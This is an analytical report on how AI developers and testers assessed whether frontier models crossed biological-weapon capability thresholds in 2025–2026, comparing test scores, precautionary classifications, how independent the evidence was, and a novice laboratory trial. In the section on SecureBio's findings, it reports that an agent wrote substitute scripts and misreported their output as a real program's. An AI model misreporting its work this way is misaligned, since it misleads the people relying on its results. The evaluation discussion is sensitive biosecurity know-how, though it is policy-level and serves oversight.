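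OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% on this test for a browsing version of o3, the reasoning model it released in April 2025. That score would have put o3 just above the median expert, but OpenAI lowered it after doing more to exclude answers that the model had looked up. Scores also depend on which questions the test includes. For a score near 40% on 108 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so a model that scores slightly below the median expert may be as good. OpenAI warns that its margins can be too narrow because they mainly capture how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same questions.

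The third test covered tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, and never published them. Every model scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Browsing raised scores a little.

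On these tests, the agent therefore seemed slightly better than o3. It did better than most individual specialists on some kinds of laboratory problems and worse than a typical specialist on others.

### What outside experts found

The best evidence that the agent differed from o3 came from SecureBio. Eight members of its AI group tried the helpful-only agent. OpenAI reports that they found it roughly as capable as o3, except that it was better at tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" useful to an attacker.

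They tested this with ten questions from World-Class Biology, a set of extremely hard questions that SecureBio had put together with very experienced biologists. They picked questions that depend on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent were no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right only about 5% of the time. That is decent evidence of a difference for such a small test. But the selection favoured the agent. Choosing questions because o3 fails them tends to understate o3's ability, and results on questions chosen to suit a web search reveal little about the rest of biology.

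SecureBio's other results were less clear. On its virology test, the agent got the ten easier questions right and the 15 hard ones wrong, just as o3 did. During two other tests, the product seemed to change and began answering after a single short burst of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's, but those two tests are poor evidence of the agent's abilities. On practical computer tasks, the agent nearly always got a perfect score for designing DNA fragments. It partly succeeded at a task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It could not install a protein-design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and misreported their output as the real program's.

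OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered questions about as well as a subject-matter expert but was less reliable when it had to operate software or carry out a series of actions.

The specialists expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills. The agent also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The High capability threshold concerns novices, and the people the specialists thought would most clearly benefit are somewhat above that level. But the specialists also thought the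 real threat was a resourceful novice who keeps trying. Months of delay would matter less to such a person, and Anthropic assumes in its own assessments that attackers have up to a year.

A separate group from Signature Science assessed the agent against the higher threshold, Critical. They found that it could summarise published work on new threats but gave no significant help in designing feasible ones.

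### Was it consistent to treat the agent as High and not o3?

OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, and the agent performed at about o3's level on most of OpenAI's tests. If the two models are equally capable, applying strict safeguards only to the agent is inconsistent. A sceptic might suspect that OpenAI based its decision on something other than capability, such as whether the safeguards were ready.

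A small difference between two models can justify different decisions if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose a company believes the threshold is between 50 and 60 on some test, with every point in that range equally likely. A model that scores 52 then has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, and one that scores 54 has a 40% chance. If the company refuses to accept a chance above 30%, it will release the first model with ordinary safeguards and the second with strict ones. The decision will seem arbitrary to someone who looks only at those two models, but a company that improves its models in small steps will face such a pair wherever it draws the line.

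The cumulative argument therefore answers the charge of inconsistency well, as long as the agent was better than o3. SecureBio's literature questions and the record score on the protocol questions modestly support that. Much of the improvement seems to have come from browsing and other tools, which matters for any proposal to limit training compute.

The cumulative argument is weaker evidence of how dangerous the agent was. It depends on o3 having been close to the threshold, which OpenAI's published tests don't establish. OpenAI may have good private reasons for its "on the cusp" judgement, but a company could make the same argument about a far weaker model simply by describing its predecessor as close. If a slight improvement was enough to require High safeguards for the agent, o3 was probably close enough to deserve them too. That would mean OpenAI should have applied them earlier, but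 it wouldn't make the decision about the agent wrong.

### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a different reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High. It wrote in the system card that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability and that it applied the classification "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". Anthropic's early commitment to ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 was a similar step.

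OpenAI's own tests showed almost no progress since o3. ChatGPT agent had the best score on the protocol questions, but every model scored below both expert scores. On the tacit-knowledge questions, o3 was still the best, and every model again scored between 63% and 80%. OpenAI switched to a harder version of the virology test, in which a model must pick out several correct statements at once. All the models beat the typical expert's 22.1%, but that figure is not comparable with the 40% for the older version.

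OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find realistic mistakes in 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. Each protocol has three questions. GPT-5 scored highest, one percentage point above o3, a difference of one or two questions out of 156.

SecureBio ran its tests ten times on each model and found much the same. OpenAI published these average scores, which also cover Grok 4, a model from the rival company xAI:

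| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 42.0% | – | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | – |

GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o3 on three of the tests and slightly higher on the fourth. All three models scored well above the human experts, who answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

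SecureBio tested both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5. The helpful-only version scored 42.9% on the human-pathogen questions, about 11 points below the ordinary version. The models rarely refused to answer these tests. Training the model not to refuse may have reduced its ability. If so, a developer who tested only the helpful-only version could underestimate the model.

SecureBio also set longer tasks, and the ordinary GPT-5 refused every one. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than the helpful-only version of o3 on two of them, slightly better on one and almost the same on another. A separate team at Microsoft judged GPT-5 qualitatively safer than o3 in several areas, including help with weapons. That team assessed the model's behaviour with its refusals in place, so its judgement does not show whether GPT-5 had less knowledge that could be dangerous.

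The charge of inconsistency is much harder to answer for GPT-5 than for the agent. GPT-5 had hardly improved on o3 in biology, so there was no new step to add to the cumulative argument. In the example above, GPT-5 would be a second model scoring 52. Readiness is still a reasonable ground for the decision, since safeguards take time to build. But the same reason would apply to a model comfortably below the threshold if a much stronger update were coming. The decision therefore adds very little to the test scores as evidence of what GPT-5 itself could do for a novice.

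### GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5

By April 2026, OpenAI had a more capable general model, GPT-5.5, which it also treated as High. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found a late test version of GPT-5.5 outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of knowledge. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and its results did not indicate a broad increase in such capabilities over the helpful-only GPT-5. These findings can both be right, because a model may get much better at answering difficult questions without becoming much more useful to experts. Neither assessment measured what novices could do with the model's help.

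OpenAI also ran a check on GPT-5.5 that fits badly with its own cumulative argument. It had decided beforehand that a 30-point increase between models on a general biochemistry test would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points more than GPT-5.4. At that rate, 22 successive models would each pass the check, although the last would score nearly 30 points more than GPT-5.4. Such a check can catch a sudden jump, but a company worried about small steps also needs to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

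In August 2025, OpenAI applied the High classification for biology and chemistry to GPT-5's reasoning model but not to the faster model that answers most questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first model in the faster Instant line that the company treats as High in those areas.

A month later, OpenAI came closer than before to confirming that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 that has extra training for life-science research and is available only to approved organisations. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that its biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". Later in the card, it returns to its usual wording and says it is "treating this launch as High capability", as it had done for GPT-5.5.

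The first sentence is about the evaluations, although it looks like a positive determination about the model. A model can reach a chosen test score without anyone having shown that it could help a novice make a weapon. The wording is also hard to limit to the specialist model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, and expected it to do worse on tests of those subjects than GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the general model with about ten times as much computation per answer. If test scores alone could put GPT-Rosalind-5.5 over the threshold, it would be difficult to argue that GPT-5.5 Pro was under it. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion, and the introduction is probably a looser statement of the position in the main text.

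### GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI explained its decision more fully than it had in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fastest, Luna. OpenAI now had an indicative threshold for each of four tests:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
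| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

Because three of the four results were above their thresholds, OpenAI concluded that the models should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that further wet-lab studies, in which people do real experiments, might change this conclusion. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that the models "warrant" a High designation and calls them "rated High". This wording sounds more definite, but it refers to the same label, which OpenAI describes as precautionary when giving its reasons.

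OpenAI makes more definite claims when it thinks the evidence supports them. In the same system card, it writes that Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold" in cybersecurity, and that one of its tests is important evidence that Sol "has High cybersecurity capability". It makes no comparable statement about biology. The difference is probably deliberate, because testers can watch a model attack a computer system but cannot safely watch a novice use a model to make a biological weapon.

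The count of three out of four is also less reliable than it looks. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may be saturated, because GPT-5.6 scored lower on them than GPT-5.5 had. On the tacit-knowledge test, the cheaper Terra scored higher than the flagship, which is another sign that the test no longer ranks models properly. That test has only 60 questions, so a score of 84.1% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the model's true level could easily be below 80%. OpenAI also counts refusals on that test as correct answers to avoid underestimating its models. This is a sensible precaution, but it raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, from 65% to 83.8%.

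The new thresholds give some idea of how cautious the 2025 decision was. Under them, GPT-5 would have passed the virology test and failed the protocol and tacit-knowledge tests, so it could have passed at most two of the four. OpenAI now classifies a model as Critical if it passes a majority of the relevant tests. If OpenAI used the same rule for High, GPT-5 would not have qualified.

That result depends on which human score the models are compared with. OpenAI says it bases three of the thresholds on an expert at the 80th percentile, but for tacit knowledge it uses the higher consensus score. If it had used the 80th percentile there too, the threshold would have been 63%, and every model it tested in 2025 would have passed. For the protocol questions, it called the same 54% a consensus score in 2025 and an 80th-percentile score in 2026. OpenAI is also still adjusting its thresholds for Critical.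 Between June and July 2026, it lowered the one for a protein-binding test from 50% to 30% and raised the one for a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%. It based the new figures on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of its own specialists.

Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5 supports the general idea behind the cumulative argument. On the four SecureBio tests in the earlier table, Sol's best configurations scored between 12 and 21 points higher than GPT-5 had eleven months before. GPT-5 had barely improved on o3, but the later models together improved a great deal. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model had important limitations in judgement and communication. These results make it more likely that recent models have crossed the threshold, but they don't show how far GPT-5,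 or the agent before it, was from High.

OpenAI dropped the word "precautionarily" a month later, in its report on updated versions of Sol and Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that results on three of the four tests were again above their thresholds, and that the company would "continue to treat" both models as High. The new wording does not appear to mark a change of position, since OpenAI describes the classification as consistent with July's and reports no new trial with people that could have settled whether the models meet the definition of High. As of that August update, OpenAI had not stated that any general-purpose model could give a novice the help that defines High capability in biology.

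## What other developers declared, and how independent the declarations are

Google DeepMind made a precautionary finding on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind could not rule out that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. In November, it announced its final conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a final conclusion about the models it released under such findings in 2025.

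### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defined the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as reached if a model could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The comparison was with someone using no generative AI, so help that people could already get from a rival's chatbot still counted, as it did under Anthropic's and OpenAI's baselines.

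Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each CCL to warn it when a model might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. In cybersecurity, both Deep Think and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold, but the company judged that neither had reached the CCL. For CBRN, Deep Think had passed the alert threshold, and the company could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. It had ruled this out for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not reached a CCL in any area, according to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025).

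Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests Google DeepMind reported. These were SecureBio's virology questions, three parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The company uses such tests mainly to identify models that are unlikely to be much help to an attacker because they cannot answer the questions. A model that can answer them may still lack other things an attacker needs.

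The finding rested more on the opinions of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with it and how much time it would save. They thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process, but disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without it. Google DeepMind did not publish their estimates. Separate outside testers found that the model sometimes made mistakes only an expert would notice, which is a serious obstacle for a novice.

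The company released Deep Think with extra safeguards against misuse, including monitoring and the power to close accounts. The security of the model's weights already met the standard for this CCL.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework and "sharpened" its definitions of critical capability levels (CCLs). Two months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said of Deep Think that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met." The report also found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below even the alert threshold.

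This is the only 2025 precautionary finding that a developer has reported resolving, so it matters how that was done. Google DeepMind did not describe the analysis or make clear whether it judged Deep Think by the old definition or the new one. Under the new definition, a model reaches the CCL if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely and how severe an attack would be, as well as on how much the model helps. The new threshold is therefore closer to a measure of risk than the old one, and a model could fall below it without being any less capable.

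The new definition and methods probably explain at least part of why Gemini 3 Pro was below an alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, and its virology score showed no statistically significant change. Expert testers did find that it gave little uplift, mostly by saving time, but it would be odd for a newer model with similar or better scores to be much less useful to an attacker. Google DeepMind describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. It may be right, but its reversal is weaker evidence about Deep Think than a second test against the original definition would have been.

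Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the CBRN alert threshold, but describes its capabilities in stronger terms than the company had used for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind had called the earlier model's information accurate and "occasionally actionable", and it said the newer one could provide "highly accurate and actionable information". Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not provide sufficiently novel, complete and detailed instructions for the critical stages.

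In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may appear below a Critical Capability Level (CCL), including in CBRN. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to change an alert threshold if a model passes it but is still far from the CCL. This is a reasonable way to correct a threshold that was set too low, but it means alerts from different years may not be comparable.

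### xAI, Meta and the developers with no published tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at eight AI developers and found that four, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing to show whether they had tested their models for biological risk. xAI had written in a draft policy only that it had "examined utilizing" four tests. This count can be useful as a picture of the industry at the time, but it went out of date within months.

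xAI published results that August, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It tested Grok 4 without safeguards, both in the version for software developers and in the version for ordinary users:

- On BioLP-Bench, which asks a model to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail, the two versions scored 47% and 44%. Human experts score 38.4%.
- On the text-only part of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 60% and 71%, against an expert average of 22.1%.
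- On WMDP's biology questions, they scored 87% and 88%.

Grok 4's virology scores are not directly comparable with the expert average. xAI left out the questions with images and did not state which answer format it used. SecureBio tested its experts in the harder multiple-answer format, which OpenAI also used for GPT-5. If xAI used an easier format, Grok 4's lead over the experts was smaller than it appears.

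xAI called biology its area of highest concern and added filters to block detailed help with critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons. It did not judge whether Grok 4 had met a capability threshold, and concluded that with its safeguards the model posed a low risk of malicious use. Yet Grok 4 had scored close to GPT-5 on two of SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High. The two companies thus described models with similar scores in very different terms, mainly because OpenAI had a rule that called for a classification and applied it cautiously. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included a CBRN assessment under the company's newer Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

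Meta was not among the four developers on Ho and Berg's list, because it had reported testing Llama 4 for CBRN and explosives risks. But it mentioned only red-teaming and gave no further details, which is too little to count as either a warning or a clearance. Meta had earlier run a text-based trial to see whether Llama 3 helped people plan. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines, among other documents, the Safety & Preparedness Report that Meta has since published for a newer model, Muse Spark.

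The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, also listed no biological or chemical tests for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 in its July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. But that month, researchers in Shanghai published their own tests of R1 and of models from Alibaba and Mistral.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's lines

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models from seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It uses two thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or released further until its risks have been reduced.

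The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, but said it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The red-line finding offers little reassurance about biology, because the laboratory proposed numerical values for the yellow lines in that area but not for the red lines.

One of those lines concerns laboratory troubleshooting. It comes from the error rates of human experts on BioLP-Bench, where they score 38.4%, and ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory procedures, where they score 79.0%:

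((100 − 38.4) + (100 − 79.0)) / 2 = 41.3%

A model crosses the line if its average error rate is lower than this. None of the 18 models did. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest, with error rates of 54.9% and 35.2%, an average of about 45%. The laboratory still did not clear the models, because it had made only a limited effort to draw out their abilities and thought some might cross the line with more effort. Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it required a safety margin.

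The yellow line for hazardous biological knowledge is harder to interpret. The laboratory averages a model's error rates on two knowledge tests with its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests, and a result below 55% counts as a warning. On the published scores, 16 of the 18 models were below that. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that refused every request in one of the two sets.

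This measure combines what a model knows with how well its developer has trained it to refuse. Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 7B knew less than o4-mini but refused far fewer harmful requests, so its score of about 35% looks more dangerous than o4-mini's score of about 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI try to remove the effect of refusals when they test for a threshold. A yellow-line warning about knowledge is therefore a different kind of result from their precautionary findings, even though the laboratory also used the words "rule out".

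### The findings side by side

The table covers the main findings from 2025 and Google DeepMind's from early 2026. It is not a complete list of developers.

| Developer or tester | Model | Date | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Treated as crossed | Planning trial, virology tasks, specialists' opinions |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Below | Similar results to an earlier model it had cleared |
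| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Below | Mostly multiple-choice tests |
| Meta | Llama 4 | By June 2025 | No details published | Tests including red-teaming |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as crossed | Trend from earlier models, outside experts |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 18 models | July 2025 | Yellow line not ruled out for most; no red line crossed | Public written tests |
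| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert reached and CCL not ruled out; CCL "not met" in November | Questioning by 15 experts |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 reasoning model | August 2025 | Treated as crossed | Scores close to o3's, readiness for later models |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August 2025 | No threshold judgement | Written knowledge tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below alert | Expert and outside testing |
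| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below alert | Full evaluation in Deep Think mode |

In these findings, no company concluded that a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Three companies treated a model as though it had or might have, and two of them also cleared models. The clearances received less attention than the precautionary findings, but they are equally relevant to judging what AI models could do at the time.

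### How many independent witnesses?

Three companies and a Chinese laboratory found within about ten weeks that they could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. Much of their evidence came from the same tests and the same few suppliers, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if each had studied the question in a different way.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used some version of SecureBio's virology questions. Shanghai AI Lab had no access to them, but it and xAI both used BioLP-Bench. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Lab used parts of LAB-Bench, and Google DeepMind, Shanghai AI Lab and xAI used WMDP. By Ho and Berg's count, benchmarks (standard sets of questions with automatic marking) made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

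Some specialists also worked for more than one company. SecureBio and Signature Science both helped Anthropic build its long virology tasks and assessed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. Anthropic also relied on Deloitte for several tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute traced OpenAI's tests to SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific.

Developers also drew on some of the same thinking about how an attack would unfold. Shanghai AI Lab based its account of the stages of a biological attack partly on work by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Forum also coordinated and helped pay for a laboratory trial with novices, which Panoplia Laboratories ran. Google DeepMind considered the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. If the shared account overstates the importance of one stage, everyone who relies on it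 may make the same mistake.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* developers each estimate how much help current models give novices. Part of the error in each estimate comes from the shared tests, which may exaggerate what a high score means in practice. Call the variance of that part *a*². The rest comes from things each developer does separately, such as running the tests and choosing experts, and has variance *b*². The variance of the average estimate is then:

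*a*² + *b*²/*n*

Adding developers reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If *a*² and *b*² are both 1, one estimate has a variance of 2 and the average of four has a variance of 1.25. Four separate, equally imprecise studies would reduce it to 0.5. The average of the four developers' estimates is therefore only as precise as 1.6 separate studies (2/1.25), and even a thousand developers would be equivalent to just under two. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how large the shared error is, but it limits how much can be learned from agreement among any number of developers.

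The same limit applies to clearances. If the written tests miss abilities that would help a beginner, several developers could wrongly clear their models at once.

The declarations may also have influenced one another. Shanghai AI Lab cited Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as signs that risks were changing faster than tests could follow. Google DeepMind had its own evidence, but it made its finding after both announcements, and a company may find it easier to announce a precaution once its rivals have.

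Several parts of the evidence were separate, however. Each developer tested its own models, so a mistake in one company's scoring would not have affected the others' results. Anthropic's was the only 2025 finding in the table that rested on a comparison of people with and without the model being assessed, which it made in a planning trial. OpenAI consulted seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists about ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind consulted 15 experts about Deep Think. The two groups used different methods, and each thought the model it assessed would help with some parts of the work. Google DeepMind did not name its experts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had also advised its rivals.

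The amount of independent evidence therefore depends on the claim. Many results support the claim that leading models in 2025 could match or beat specialists on some written laboratory problems. The claim that those models could help a novice make a weapon has much less support, mainly one small planning trial and the opinions of a few groups of experts. For that claim, the declarations probably amount to two or three independent studies at most, and the only company that reported a final conclusion about its model placed it below the threshold.

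## What written tests and trials with novices show about real-world help

When developers made their precautionary findings in 2025, they had little evidence from people who had worked with the models. In February 2026, researchers published two larger studies of novices using models of that generation, and the results seem to conflict. Novices with models were no more likely to finish the main tasks in a laboratory than novices with only the internet, but they answered biology questions at a computer far more accurately. Both studies help show what the developers' written tests had measured.

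### Why a high score is ambiguous

In June 2025, Ho and Berg argued that a low score on a biological test is more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, because an assistant that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to help a beginner solve them. A high score is "highly ambiguous", because a model may answer well and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

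The ambiguity arises partly because the tests are saturated. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most public biology tests. By mid-2025, they had overtaken the experts and were approaching perfect scores on most tests. If the scores reflected real ability to help make a weapon, some amateurs would have been close to being able to make one around then. Ho and Berg thought this was possible, but the tests could not confirm it.

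A right answer is stronger evidence of danger on some tests than on others. Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's virology test the most informative, because its questions cover practical problems and were meant to have answers that can't be found online. LAB-Bench's questions about faulty protocols are less realistic, because a real attacker could read the correct published version. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, so Grok 4's 87% on WMDP's biology questions is weaker evidence of danger than its virology score.

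Outsiders know much less about developers' private tests. Developers withhold details that could help an attacker, but they also leave out harmless facts, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. They rarely run one another's private tests, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

Written tests also leave out the physical work, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle to making a weapon. These gaps make the results ambiguous, and ambiguous results cannot show that a model is below a threshold. This is why Ho and Berg could doubt the evidence of danger and still find Anthropic's precaution largely justified.

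### What a low score can miss

A test score can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 shows how the answer format can hide an improvement. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology test in a single-answer format, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later used the harder multiple-answer format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Scores on the easier version may already have reached a ceiling.

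Better tools can also raise a model's performance after its developer has tested it. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence on "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan a task, run other programs and act on the results, and conclude that it can make a system more capable than the model alone. In one of their examples, junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments with the help of a system built around a language model.

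Anthropic intends its safety margin to allow for such gains. A developer cannot assume that this underestimate of a model cancels out the ambiguity of high scores, because the two problems have different causes and nobody has measured the size of either.

### What developers should disclose

Fuller reporting would solve part of the problem. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

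| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The kind of attacker and ability in question, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and an example question |
| Construction and marking | The number and format of the questions, and who marked the answers and how |
| Drawing out the ability | The exact model version, the safeguards running during the test, and the prompts and tools |
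| Model results | Typical and best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human participants were chosen and how they scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what results would have overturned it, likely near-term progress, the time allowed for review, and any notable disagreements |

A developer earns full credit for the rule-in and rule-out scores only if it also says whether it set them before or after running the test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

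Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, so a report needs to meet only 23. At least one report fully met eight of these 23, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

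The omissions can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. The comparison overstates the model's relative performance on virology, where the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Google DeepMind may still have been right to place the model below its risk threshold, but readers could not have learned from the original report that it was performing at expert level.

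STREAM does not cover red-teaming or trials with people. It grades only how tests are reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test. Full disclosure would let outsiders see what a test measured, but they would still have to judge how much that matters in a laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, particularly skills learned through practice, such as keeping a culture sterile or seeing that cells are unhealthy. A multiple-choice test cannot measure these skills, and writing a plan does not require them. Sceptics also point out that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention.

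Ho and Berg think both objections have some merit but may be overstated. Virologists discussing the risks of synthetic viruses treat manual skill as one of several obstacles, not the central one. Some tacit knowledge also involves judgement, such as recognising why an experiment failed, and SecureBio's questions do test that. Many people also already have access to a laboratory.

Other critics go further, arguing in an analysis described by Chan and colleagues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA. This claim is serious because it concerns a complete process rather than a set of exam questions. But novices must also be able to follow the guidance, and researchers have to test that in a laboratory.

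### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects, so they resembled the people with basic technical backgrounds described in the developers' thresholds. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

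Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. The tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

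The model group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini. They also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The trial included two of the models that developers had treated as over a threshold, Opus 4 and GPT-5. Participants could switch freely between models, so the results do not isolate the effect of either one. The models ran without safety classifiers like those Anthropic had added to Opus 4. They were not necessarily helpful-only models, but refusals probably mattered little because the tasks were harmless.

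The trial's main measure, which the researchers chose before it began, was how many people completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the main result is based on nine successes.

### What nine successes can exclude

Dividing one success rate by the other gives the risk ratio:

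(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

Taken literally, this means people with models were about a fifth less likely to succeed. But if one more person in the model group had finished and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23 and the models would have seemed to help. Hong and colleagues report a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the rate with models could have been from about 1.6% to 17%.

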